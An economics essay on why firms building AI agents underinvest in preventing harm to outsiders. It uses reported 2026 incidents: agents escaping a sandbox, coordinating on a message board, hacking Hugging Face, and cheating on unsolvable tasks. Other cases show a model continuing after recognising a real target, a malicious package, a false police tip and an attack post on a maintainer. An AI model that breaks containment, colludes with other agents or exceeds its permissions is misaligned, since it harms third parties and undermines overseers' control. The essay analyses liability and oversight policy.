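# Why firms building AI agents underinvest in preventing harm to third parties

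## AI agents and the outsiders they can harm

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as browsing the web, running code or sending messages, with little step-by-step human direction. Many of those actions involve websites, servers and inboxes that belong to other people, so an agent's mistakes can harm someone who never bought it, used it or agreed to the risk. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that its agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during testing.

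Many economists would expect firms that build AI agents to spend too little on preventing harm to outsiders. Such harm may be an externality, a cost that an activity puts on others and that its price does not include. Or the problem may be moral hazard, where a firm takes too little care because someone else bears the loss and cannot see how careful the firm was. Sceptics answer that developers already have a lot to lose from a bad incident, and that an accident is weak evidence of neglect.

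### Customers and outsiders

The developer is the firm that trains the model or builds the agent. The deployer is the firm or person that puts the agent to work, and the user is whoever gives it instructions. One firm can fill all three roles. A third party, or outsider, is anyone harmed by an agent who has no contract with its developer or deployer covering that harm. Care is the money, time or capability a developer gives up to make harm less likely or less severe. Examples include paying people to watch an agent's logs and selling an agent that stops trying sooner than it could.

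Suppose a furniture shop deploys an agent to find cheaper suppliers, and the agent orders forty chairs in the wrong size. The shop loses money, but it can demand a refund, insist on a lower price next year or move to a rival developer, and it will probably complain to other shopkeepers. The developer loses sales as a result. The next week, the agent finds a stray password, uses it to open a wholesaler's private price list, and knocks the wholesaler's order page offline for a day. The wholesaler is not the developer's customer, so it had no chance to refuse the product and cannot negotiate a lower price or switch to a rival.

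The shop may be happy, since it now has the price list. Pressure from customers leads developers to build agents that suit customers, and it protects outsiders only as far as customers care about them. Some customers will care, since the wholesaler might sue the shop or stop selling to it.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The fullest account of an agent harming an outsider comes from July 2026, when agents running inside OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, and the other was a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most the models could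 do. It relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to keep the agents away from other systems.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI partly blamed the test, which included 198 tasks that no model had ever solved. Some of these may have been impossible, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. Although OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, they began leaving one another messages on an internal software service, and on July 8 they used it to reach the public internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the improvised message board, of which about 700 joined the attack.

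The agents targeted Hugging Face because it seemed likely to hold material about the test. They started with login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, then ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers, gained full control of at least one machine and copied four private code repositories. Fortune (2026) reported that the attack ran from July 9 to July 13 and involved about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. The forensic analysis summarised by The Decoder found that the agents were active for about two and a half days.

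The agents harmed other people too. They took over a program that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was running there, and used it as a base. They copied a private file from one user's account and stored stolen material in the account of a user of another service, which OpenAI does not name. None of these people had dealings with OpenAI over its tests. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, but Hugging Face counts as an outsider here because an account with a hosting site is hardly an agreement about who pays when the customer's agents break in.

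Hugging Face, not OpenAI, discovered the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described how its detection system had flagged the activity and how its staff had closed the way in. The company had also reported the attack to law enforcement. It could tell that an autonomous agent was responsible, but not whose. On July 17 OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data had been affected. Two days later an alarm flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's research systems. Staff investigating the alarm found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. On July 20, a week after the attack ended, the two companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same event.

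Warnings had appeared since the spring. In early May an agent in a training run tried to get around a block on internet access and failed. By May 26 other agents had succeeded, and around then an internal team noticed both the message board and the forbidden access. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert that responders traced to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On July 4 the software service crashed under the agents' activity, and responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it with new restrictions, told the software's maker about the flaw and resumed its cyber tests on July 7, but agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

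Hugging Face bore most of the cost to outsiders. It rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, brought in forensic specialists and had staff working around the clock. Its staff also lost time because of other developers' precautions. When they submitted the attack logs to leading commercial models, safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff switched to an open-weight Chinese model that they could run themselves. Filters that protect outsiders from deliberate misuse had hindered an outsider responding to a different danger.

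After the attack, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to build defences (ITPro, *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*). OpenAI gave the company access to a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer limits on cybersecurity work (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*). OpenAI's technical report mentions no payment. Alabama's attorney general has sent OpenAI a subpoena (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*), but it remains unsettled who is liable when an agent hacks a company (Stan, 2026, *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*).

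The repairs OpenAI announced in August are a fair example of the precautions a developer of agents can take. The company is removing network access from its research systems and putting high-risk model code behind two separate layers of isolation. It is building tools to halt a test quickly and writing rules for which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate. It is also extending its use of software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of misconduct. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a flag, and it expects them to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

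OpenAI had used that monitoring before, mainly on its staff's everyday coding agents and less on research runs. The company estimates that the current version, if it had been running in July, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. But engineers improved the monitor after studying the breach, so it should do well on that event.

### Other cases from 2026

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 test runs and found three outside organisations whose systems Claude models had entered. The models had been told in their prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular,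 the firm that ran the test environment. In the most serious case, a model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data, and it carried on after its reasoning showed that it had recognised the target as real.

In another of the three cases, a model uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, intending it for a fictional company. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security firm, whose credentials the model then collected and used. Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular could have identified those 15 systems in advance. In September, Anthropic found a fourth case, dating from January 2026, in which a model altered settings and read personal information on someone else's system (SecurityWeek, *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, 2026). The victims bore the cost of the clean-up.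 Anthropic said in July that it was helping the two organisations it had managed to reach, but did not mention paying them.

Meta's case became public in August. Its model hacked another company during a test after Irregular, which was also Meta's contractor, mistakenly left internet access open, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the model changed the victim's internal systems. Neither account names the victim, so readers cannot tell how much damage it suffered or whether Meta compensated it.

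Testers sometimes give AI agents open internet access deliberately. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, did so with Claude Mythos 5, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anyone harmed could have sought compensation from either the deployer, a public agency, or the developer, a private company.

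On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about the killing, it filled in the police form, posing as someone who might have seen a suspect. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions barred logging in, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but did not bar sending forms. Neither the police nor Anthropic knew about the tip until the company found it in its logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic made it public on October 9, and the police called the delay "unacceptable".

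The false tip did almost no harm. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *An Anthropic model submitted a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* that the police system had marked it as spam, and it does not seem to have diverted any officers. But the spam filter belonged to the police. If the message had got through, detectives would have spent time on it, and someone who happened to fit the story might have come under suspicion.

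In February 2026, an AI agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used Python plotting library, after he rejected code the agent had submitted. The attack took up his time and put his reputation at risk, and at first nobody could tell him who had started the agent. There is no sign that anyone compensated him.

AI agents have done similar but milder things to government websites. OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had collected public information in unexpected ways from two Securities and Exchange Commission sites and from the Census Bureau. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports two crude, unsuccessful hacking attempts, one on a US Department of Education site and one on Canada's national archive, along with aggressive probing of many other agencies. It found no case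 in which an agent obtained non-public information. The Department of Education checked its systems and saw no effect, according to *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026). Taxpayers paid for that check. Anthropic's October disclosure also covered government sites, according to *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026), and it included models that got around restrictions on data their owners offer only for a fee. Those owners lose sales, which is a different harm from the general load that automated crawlers put on websites.

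### Sorting the harms

These cases differ in ways that matter for any remedy. A developer and a likely victim can negotiate precautions and price only if one can identify the other beforehand. Otherwise, someone else has to set the terms. Victims who cannot trace the harm cannot claim for it, however generous the law is. Courts also treat a broken leg, a lost sale and a damaged reputation differently.

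| Case | Could anyone identify the victim beforehand? | Could the victim trace the harm? | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | In part: agents had been using its site since May | Yes, once the two companies compared evidence | Financial |
| Anthropic's tests, direct break-ins | No | Only through the developer's logs | Financial |
| Anthropic's tests, harmful package | No: anyone who installed it | Only through the developer's logs | Financial |
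| Meta's test | No | Unclear | Financial |
| False police tip | No: the pages were random | Only through the developer's logs | Reputational, had police believed it; some risk to public money |
| Attack on the maintainer | As one of a group: people who review agents' code | To the agent, but not at first to its deployer | Reputational |
| Government websites | As one of a group: sites with useful public data | In part | Financial, and small |

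Some of these entries are judgement calls, and Hugging Face is the hardest to place. Agents had used exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, so anyone reading the logs closely would have seen that the company was a likely target, but this came to light only in the July investigation. Stolen data does not fit neatly under any of the kinds of harm. It is listed as financial here because most of the victim's costs come from the clean-up, though a person whose private records an agent has read may disagree.

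To trace harm to its source, victims have to notice that something happened and then find out whose agent did it, and they can fail at either step. The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed nothing. Hugging Face noticed within days but could not tell whose agent was responsible, and it is still unclear who was behind some of the probing of government sites. Victims often depend on the developer to look for incidents and disclose them. Google knew in July of three cases in which its model had entered real companies' systems, and disclosed them in September after the *Wall Street Journal* asked, as Willison (2026) recounts. Google said it had not disclosed them earlier because the model had stopped each time and done no harm. That may be true, but the known cases are probably a poor guide to how many there have been.

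No case in the table involves physical injury. An agent that works through a browser can injure someone only indirectly, for example through a hospital's computers. Driverless cars are the obvious exception among today's AI systems, and they have a much longer record of harming strangers.

### When is care too low?

A developer spends too little on care when another dollar would reduce other people's expected losses by more than a dollar. That reduction is the size of the harm multiplied by how much the extra care lowers its probability. If a dollar spent on monitoring would spare outsiders two dollars of loss on average, the developer should spend it. Once the next dollar would spare them only fifty cents, it is better spent elsewhere, even though some harm will still occur.

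An incident therefore does not prove that a firm took too little care. A firm that spent exactly the right amount on prevention would still have accidents, and after any accident someone can point to a precaution that would have stopped it. The decision on June 27 to let the ExploitGym run continue should be judged by the risk as it appeared that day, even though delaying an OpenAI test looks minor in hindsight. That risk should be weighed against the delays from stopping for every similar alert, most of which may come to nothing. No one has published figures for either. Likewise, the fact that the police tip did no damage is weak evidence that the instructions behind it were careful enough.

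Most of these cases also come from tests with safeguards turned down. OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software used in its commercial products. Firms may take quite different levels of care in testing and in the products they sell.

The Hugging Face case also doesn't show why OpenAI took too little care, if it did. The agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, and OpenAI later shut down the model that had led the attack. A firm that ignored only outsiders' losses would have protected itself better. OpenAI's staff may have misjudged what the agents could do, in which case making OpenAI pay for Hugging Face's losses might have helped less than one would hope. Or the warnings may have been ignored because stopping would have meant a measurable loss for the company, while the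 people most at risk had no way to influence the decision.

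## The view that harm to outsiders goes unpriced

Economists have worried for more than a century about decisions that harm people who have no say in them. A. C. Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) distinguished what an investment earns for the investor from what it adds to society. Investors look at their own earnings, so too much money goes into investments that harm other people.

Pigou was thinking of businesses that, while serving a paying customer, harm someone who cannot make them pay. Smoke from factory chimneys damages buildings and vegetables, and townspeople spend more on laundry and artificial light. The factory's prices cover its coal and wages but not these losses. He also described a landowner whose rabbits overrun the farm next door. If the farmer is the landowner's tenant, a lower rent can make up for the damage, but a neighbour who isn't a tenant pays the landowner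 no rent that could be lowered. The wholesaler whose order page went down because of the furniture shop's agent is in the same position as that neighbour.

Pigou argued that rewriting the contract cannot help, because the injured person is not a party to it, but that the state can tax the harmful activity. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, disputed the usual conclusion that a factory that causes harm should pay, partly because the two sides might reach an agreement.

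Pigou did not count a loss as a social cost if someone else gained as much. When a better method of production lowers prices, for example, customers gain what older producers lose. So a wholesaler that loses a sale because the shop's agent found a cheaper supplier has not suffered an externality in this sense. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which calls harm to outsiders an "externality of action", includes a rival's lost revenue among the effects of an agent's mistaken order. By Pigou's reasoning, the lost revenue is a social cost only to the extent that nobody else gains it.

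Medema (2020), in *“Exceptional and Unimportant”?*, found that economists mostly ignored such harms for three decades after Pigou's book, and that the word "externality" entered the economics literature only in 1957. Around then, economists studying traffic, fisheries and pollution revived the idea of externalities, and it became the basis of environmental economics. In 1971 Allen Kneese, who had helped shape that field, complained that its standard models, with two parties and no passage of time, were too simple for real pollution.

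### The argument applied to AI

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then working at OpenAI, expected AI companies to spend too little on preventing harm to non-customers unless something made the companies pay for that harm. They began with a recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a possible brake fault, which could have injured pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' buyers. They assumed that companies care only about profit, though they did not believe this and treated it as a worst case.

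The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares many potential harms from AI to pollution and tobacco. It adds that firms tend to neglect harm that is hard to estimate or that comes long after the decision that caused it. In the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues argue that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace. Their example is a system that someone uses to make fake intimate images, where the price of the product does not reflect the harm to the person shown.

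These arguments are theoretical. The 2025 edition acknowledges that direct studies of safety spending in the AI market were lacking, and it draws on evidence from other industries, such as early airlines that cut corners when their margins were thin. It also acknowledges that damage to a company's reputation could motivate more care than short-term competition suggests. Neither edition estimates how far developers' safety spending falls short.

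### A model of accidents

Economists who study accident law usually put the argument as a short piece of algebra. A developer spends *x* on care. The chance of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as *x* rises, but each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. An accident costs outsiders *h*. Society does best when the total of care and expected harm is as small as possible:

minimise *x + p(x)h*

At the minimum, one more dollar of care reduces expected harm by exactly one dollar. Writing *p′(x)* for the change in the chance of an accident per extra dollar, which is a negative number, the condition is:

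*−p′(x)h = 1*

Now suppose the developer bears only a share *s* of the harm. It minimises *x + s·p(x)h* instead, and it stops spending when:

*−s·p′(x)h = 1*, or equivalently *−p′(x)h = 1/s*

A developer that bears a share *s* of the harm stops spending on care when another dollar would still save outsiders 1/*s* dollars. If it bears 35% of the harm, it turns down precautions that would save outsiders up to $2.86 per dollar spent, and if it bears 10%, up to $10. Only a developer that bears all the harm chooses the level of care that is best for society.

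Take an agent that might cause a single accident costing outsiders $200 million, and a developer that can choose between four levels of care.

| Care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total social cost | Developer's cost if it bears 35% | Developer's cost if it bears 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0m | 10% | $20m | $20m | $7m | $2m |
| $2m | 5% | $10m | $12m | $5.5m | $3m |
| $5m | 2% | $4m | $9m | $6.4m | $5.4m |
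| $8m | 1% | $2m | $10m | $8.7m | $8.2m |

Spending $5 million on care is best for society. Another $3 million would prevent only $2 million of expected harm. A developer that bears 35% of the harm spends only $2 million, because the next $3 million would prevent $6 million of expected harm but save the developer only $2.1 million. A developer that bears 10% spends nothing, because the first $2 million would save it only $1 million. The total cost to society is then $20 million, compared with $9 million if the developer had spent $5 million.

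With these numbers, a developer must bear at least a fifth of the harm before it spends anything, and at least half before it spends $5 million. It can bear less than all of the harm and still spend that much only because the example has so few levels of care. If the developer could vary its spending dollar by dollar, bearing anything less than all of the harm would lower its care a little.

The model also leaves out competition, which both editions of the International AI Safety Report treat as a separate problem. Training a leading AI model is expensive but serving one more customer costs little, so the developer in front can take much of the market. As Bengio and colleagues point out, a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose sales to a less careful rival. Those lost sales are a cost to the developer but mostly not to society, because the customers still get an agent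 from someone else. A developer could therefore skimp on precautions that delay a release even if it paid for all the harm it did.

### What could make the developer's share small

The share *s* includes all the developer's costs from harming outsiders, such as damages, fines and lost sales. It is an average over all accidents, including those nobody traces to the developer. If victims traced half of the accidents to the developer and it paid 70% of their losses in those cases, *s* would be 35%. The share could be lower still if the developer lacked the assets to pay, although *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports little evidence that the major AI developers would be unable to.

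Victims may be unable to trace an agent's actions to its developer, as with the false police tip. Even if they can, they may have to show that the developer was careless, which requires knowing how the developer trained and tested the model. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that companies often treat such information as commercially sensitive.

An agent can also do a little damage to many people. If the $200 million loss in the example fell on two million people, each would lose $100, and hardly anyone would hire a lawyer over that. A class action can combine small claims, but only once someone has noticed the pattern and identified who caused it. The agent may also repeat a mistake quickly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of an agent that places forty mistaken orders before anyone looks.

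Responsibility is hard to divide when an AI agent places orders that harm third parties. Suppose a seller's web page misled the agent, a retrieval tool passed the page on, the model followed it, and the firm using the agent let it buy things without frequent checks. Several companies may have supplied these parts. If a court made three of them each pay for a third of the harm, the victims would be fully compensated, but each company would weigh its precautions against only a third of the loss. *Delegation Rights* (2026) reaches a similar result in a model where users, agents and online platforms bargain over the gains from automation. The side that invests in the agent gets only part of the benefit of making it safer, so it invests too little in reducing risk to third parties unless liability, certification or some payment makes up the difference.

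Customers may not push for care either. A car buyer who wants good brakes to protect passengers also protects pedestrians, but with agents the interests of customers and outsiders can conflict. If a shop sends an agent to get a price list, an agent that gives up at a locked page is safer for the page's owner but less useful to the shop. It is unclear how often such conflicts arise, since many customers would also dislike an agent that ignores limits, if only because it might ignore theirs.

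An anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, argued that developers would never be held liable for AI that caused human extinction. That is true, but the developer's owners and staff would also die. Askell and colleagues point out more generally that a disaster large enough to harm the company or its customers is not wholly external, though the company may still give it too little weight.

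### Safety spending along the supply chain

Most firms that use agents buy access to a model from another company, so it matters how the buyer and seller share the cost of safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models this mathematically, with one provider selling access to a language model to several competing firms. In Tsoy's example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. An agency whose chatbot does this loses reputation or pays a fine, but the provider loses nothing directly.

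The provider moves first and decides how much safety training to do. Each firm then negotiates a fee with the provider, adds safety training of its own, and decides how much to sell. A firm's cost per unit of sales is:

*a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β*

Here *n* is the amount of safety data the provider uses and *k* is the amount the firm adds. *b* reflects how much accidents cost the firm, and *β* reflects how quickly training reduces them. The number *ρ*, between 0 and 1, allows for the provider's general-purpose data being less useful to a travel agency than the agency's own. The cost *a* would remain even with a perfectly trained model.

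The provider cares about safety only because firms will pay more for a safer model, and bargaining leaves it with part of that gain. With a flat subscription fee and equal bargaining power, it keeps half of the gain. If *ρ* is 0.5 and the firms are also doing some training, Tsoy's formulas imply that the provider uses about a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. The firms would be better off if they jointly paid the provider to use more, but each negotiates separately and leaves the others to pay.

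This shortfall does not always make the product less safe. In the model, the firms make up for whatever training the provider leaves out, until they reach their target level of safety. This is wasteful because every firm pays for training that the provider could have done once for all of them. The product is less safe only if the best amount of provider training exceeds what the firms would aim for on their own.

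Tsoy also finds, more surprisingly, that competition between the firms can raise safety spending. A firm that reduces its accident costs can charge less and take customers from its rivals. The industry gains nothing when customers switch, so each firm spends more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. With four firms and a product similarity of 0.5, where 1 means identical, Tsoy's formulas imply that a firm gains twice as much from cutting its accident costs as the industry does.

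But adding rivals does not always make products safer. Competition also reduces each firm's sales and profits, and the level of safety that firms aim for falls as their number grows. The result does not address the concern that developers race each other to release AI models, because the basic model has a single provider.

The important limit for outsiders is that *b* covers only accidents that cost the deploying firm something. If the wholesaler never learns whose agent took its order page offline, the accident costs the shop nothing, so *b* is zero for such harm. When *b* is zero in Tsoy's formulas, neither the firms nor the provider does any extra safety training, however fierce the competition, because competition only strengthens a reason to be careful that already exists. The result is therefore more reassuring for the shop's customers, and for outsiders who can sue the shop or stop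 dealing with it, than for anyone else.

In an extension, Tsoy makes the provider liable as well. If this only splits the existing liability between the provider and the firms, the provider passes its share on through its fees and safety spending stays the same. So the earlier worry about three companies paying a third each may be exaggerated where the companies can negotiate easily. Safety spending then depends on how much of the outsider's loss the companies together pay.

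Tsoy lists other limits. The analysis assumes that the firms are all alike, that accidents are everyday errors rather than catastrophes, and that access to the model does not let one firm drive the others out of business. The equations rest on assumed relationships and use no data on actual safety spending.

### How well the comparison with pollution fits

A factory emits smoke every working day, so an inspector can measure it, but an agent may run for months without harming anyone and then cause a serious accident. The developer's record is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous the agent is. Suppose two developers each release ten agents like the one in the example, and one spends $2 million on care for each agent while the other spends $5 million. The less careful developer has a 60% chance of no accidents, and the more careful one has an 82% chance. Each will probably have a clean record,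 although the less careful developer imposes two and a half times as much expected harm.

Anyone who wanted to charge developers for the risk they create would have to estimate it from tests, near misses and engineers' judgement. This practical difficulty does not refute the externality argument, because a developer that bears 10% of the harm has too little reason to take care whether or not anyone can measure the risk. But it does make environmental policy, which can often put a price on each tonne emitted, a less helpful guide than readers might expect from the shared vocabulary.

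Delay matters less for AI agents than for tobacco or air pollution, which may take decades to make people ill. The break-ins of 2026 did their damage within days. Where months went by, as with the Philadelphia tip, it was because nobody had looked. If someone discovers the harm, a developer deciding how much to spend on monitoring this year could well face the consequences this year.

Kneese's criticism of simple models applies here too. The accident model has one developer, one possible accident and a known loss, while the Hugging Face attack had several victims. The model also leaves out that developers learn from accidents and potential victims learn to protect themselves. The gap between private and social cost remains, but these simplifications make the figures in any worked example a poor guide to what a real developer should spend on prevention.

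The comparison with pollution is useful in one respect, because it draws attention to how much a firm produces as well as how cleanly. Even clean factories emit something, so more production means more pollution. Similarly, even when developers are careful, each use of an agent carries some risk, so the total harm grows as people use agents more. If the price of using an agent leaves out that remaining harm, people will use it too much.

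Tsoy finds a complication of this kind in an extension that counts harm to consumers that the firms do not pay for. Safety training reduces the harm from each sale but cannot eliminate it, and it also lowers the firms' costs, so they sell more. If the harm that training cannot remove is large enough, using the AI model less would do more good than training it further, so the best level of safety training can be lower than it would be if none of this harm existed.

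Care alone may not be enough. Suppose the agent in the running example is worth $8 million to its developer and customers together, after every cost except care and accidents. Even at the best level of care, society bears $5 million in care and $4 million in expected harm. That total of $9 million exceeds the agent's value, so it would be better not to release it. But a developer that had to spend the $5 million and paid nothing for the remaining harm would still have a product worth $3 million, and would release it.

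## The view that hidden care and limited assets are to blame

A developer that never has to compensate outsiders for harm will neglect them even if it is rich and publishes every precaution it takes. Economists who blame moral hazard add to that argument, but they use the term for two separate problems. One is hidden action, where someone relies on a firm and cannot see how careful it is. This matters mostly to people who deal with the developer. The other is the judgment-proof problem, where a firm could owe more than it owns, so its victims bear any losses beyond its assets. This can directly make a developer careless towards strangers.

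### Hidden action

The term "moral hazard" comes from insurance. Kenneth Arrow observed in 1963 that people with medical insurance tend to use more medical care, and Mark Pauly replied in 1968 that this is an ordinary response to a lower price, not a moral failing. Bengt Holmström set out the general problem in 1979. An employer sees the results of a worker's effort but not the effort itself. The worker has little reason to try unless pay depends on results, but then the worker also suffers for bad luck. Holmström showed that any extra evidence of effort, however rough, allows a better contract.

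An insurer that covers an AI developer is in much the same position as the employer. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electric utility that has less reason to train its nuclear plant operators once it is insured, because the insurer cannot tell how well they are trained. Insurers can usually check whether a firm has installed a safety device and set the premium to match, but behaviour is harder to check. An insurer could verify that OpenAI had put its test machines behind two layers of isolation, but it could not easily have known how on-call staff would treat an alert like the one on June 27. For the same reason, *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that forcing firms to insure tends to improve care only when insurers can observe it.

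Investors and customers have a similar problem. The furniture shop can see whether its agent found cheaper chairs, but not how long the developer spent testing what the agent does when it reaches a locked page.

Hidden action describes the wholesaler's position badly because the wholesaler has no contract with the developer. If the developer's precautions were public, the wholesaler could see that the developer spends nothing on monitoring, but it would still have no purchase to cancel. If the precautions were secret but the developer had to compensate every victim in full and could afford to, it would take the right amount of care, because it knows its own precautions and would bear the cost of any harm. Secrecy alone therefore can't explain why a developer underinvests in preventing harm to third parties.

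Hidden care can make the neglect worse, though. A victim who has to prove carelessness needs evidence in the developer's logs. A website owner who cannot tell careful developers from careless ones has to block all their agents or none. And a shop that would pay more for an agent that respects other people's systems cannot identify one, so the careful developer earns nothing extra.

### A developer that cannot pay

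Shavell's main subject was injurers with too little money. Someone with $30,000 loses the same amount whether a court awards $30,000 or $100,000, so the other $70,000 has no effect on how careful they are. In the notation of the accident model, a developer with assets *y* smaller than the harm *h* minimises:

*x + p(x)y*

Suppose the developer of the agent that might cause a $200 million accident is now strictly liable, victims trace every accident to it, and courts award full damages. The developer has only $70 million, however. Its expected total cost is $7 million if it spends nothing on care, $5.5 million if it spends $2 million, $6.4 million if it spends $5 million, and $8.7 million if it spends $8 million. It therefore spends $2 million, although spending $5 million would be best for society.

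These are the same figures as for the developer that bore 35% of the harm, because $70 million is 35% of $200 million, but the remedies differ. If the share is 35% because many victims fail to trace the harm or recover only part of it, a court could make up the difference by nearly tripling the damages in the cases that succeed. Tripling the award against a developer with $70 million changes nothing, since it already loses all its assets. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan propose distinguishing injurers who escape liability from those who cannot pay, two groups that earlier writers had treated as the same.

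A developer can have limited assets and also avoid being traced for some of its accidents. Suppose victims traced only half of the accidents to the developer with $70 million. It would expect to lose $3.5 million if it took no care and $3.75 million if it spent $2 million on care, including that $2 million, so it would spend nothing.

Limited assets also encourage firms to release products they should not. The agent in the example is worth $8 million before the cost of care and accidents. With $2 million of care, it costs society $12 million but this developer only $5.5 million, so the developer releases it.

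A negligence rule can do better. Suppose courts require $5 million of care and can tell whether the developer took it. A developer that spends the $5 million owes nothing after an accident, so its total cost is $5 million. If it spends only $2 million, its total expected cost, including liability, is $5.5 million.

| Developer's assets | Care under strict liability | Care under negligence |
|---|---|---|
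| Under $40m | $0 | $0 |
| $40m to $60m | $2m | $2m |
| $60m to $100m | $2m | $5m |
| $100m or more | $5m | $5m |

Shavell proved that the same pattern holds in general, but he treated care as effort that does not use up the injurer's money. When care does cost money, *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds the opposite ranking, with strict liability leading to more care than negligence. In the running example, negligence still does better even if the developer pays for care out of its $70 million, so the ranking seems to depend on the details of the model.

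The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan prefers negligence for AI developers partly because of this result. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion whose model has a 2% chance of doing $200 billion of harm. Spending $10 million would cut the chance to 1%, $50 million to 0.5%, and $200 million to 0.1%. Ramakrishnan expects negligence to give the developer a significant incentive to choose the two more expensive options.

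The arithmetic supports this only for the $50 million option. If courts require $50 million of care, complying is cheaper than spending $10 million and expecting to lose another $50 million. But if they require $200 million, the amount that is best for society, the developer is better off spending $10 million and risking bankruptcy.

A more basic difficulty is that negligence works only if a court can compare what the developer did with what it should have done, and outsiders cannot see how much care the developer took. Negligence works better when developers have limited assets, at least in Shavell's model, but it is also the rule that hidden care weakens most.

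### What developers could pay

Leading developers could pay for accidents like the known ones of 2026. *After the AI Crash* (2026) puts 2025 revenue at $13 billion for OpenAI and $4 billion for Anthropic. Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing, which is less than 1% of OpenAI's revenue. The $200 million accident in the example is 5% of Anthropic's. But OpenAI forecasts negative cash flow until 2030, so it would have to pay a very large award out of investors' money. Google and Meta have other profitable businesses to draw on.

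Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, imagines someone using an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. Anthropic, which Ball valued at $800 billion, would be insolvent long before it had paid for the damage. Ball concludes that a developer has "little incentive" to prevent such catastrophes if prevention is costly today.

Baker (2026), in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, accepts the structure of this argument but thinks Ball's conclusion is too strong. A firm that could lose everything has a large incentive to avoid doing so, though a smaller one than society would want. Baker assumes that any claim above $400 billion would bankrupt a firm worth $800 billion, because much of its value is goodwill, so all such claims would have the same effect on it. If the chance of the $5 trillion disaster is 1 in 10,000, the expected harm is $500 million,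 but the firm's expected loss is $40 million.

Baker assumes that the earliest spending on safety does the most good, so the firm in this example, which bears 8% of the harm, would spend more than 8% of the best amount for society. Baker calculates that it would spend $13.3 million, while the best amount would be $35.2 million. At the firm's level of spending, care and remaining harm together would cost society about $122 million, compared with $44 million at the better level.

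Baker may be understating the incentive. If a $400 billion claim would bankrupt the firm, its owners would lose the whole $800 billion, and on the same assumptions the firm would spend about $19 million. But these results depend on a curve that Baker chose for illustration. In the running example, where the first step in care costs $2 million, a developer that bears 10% of the harm spends nothing.

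A high valuation can encourage care even when the firm has too few liquid assets to compensate victims. The owners of an $800 billion company have a lot to lose in a disaster, even if most of that value would vanish and victims could collect little of it.

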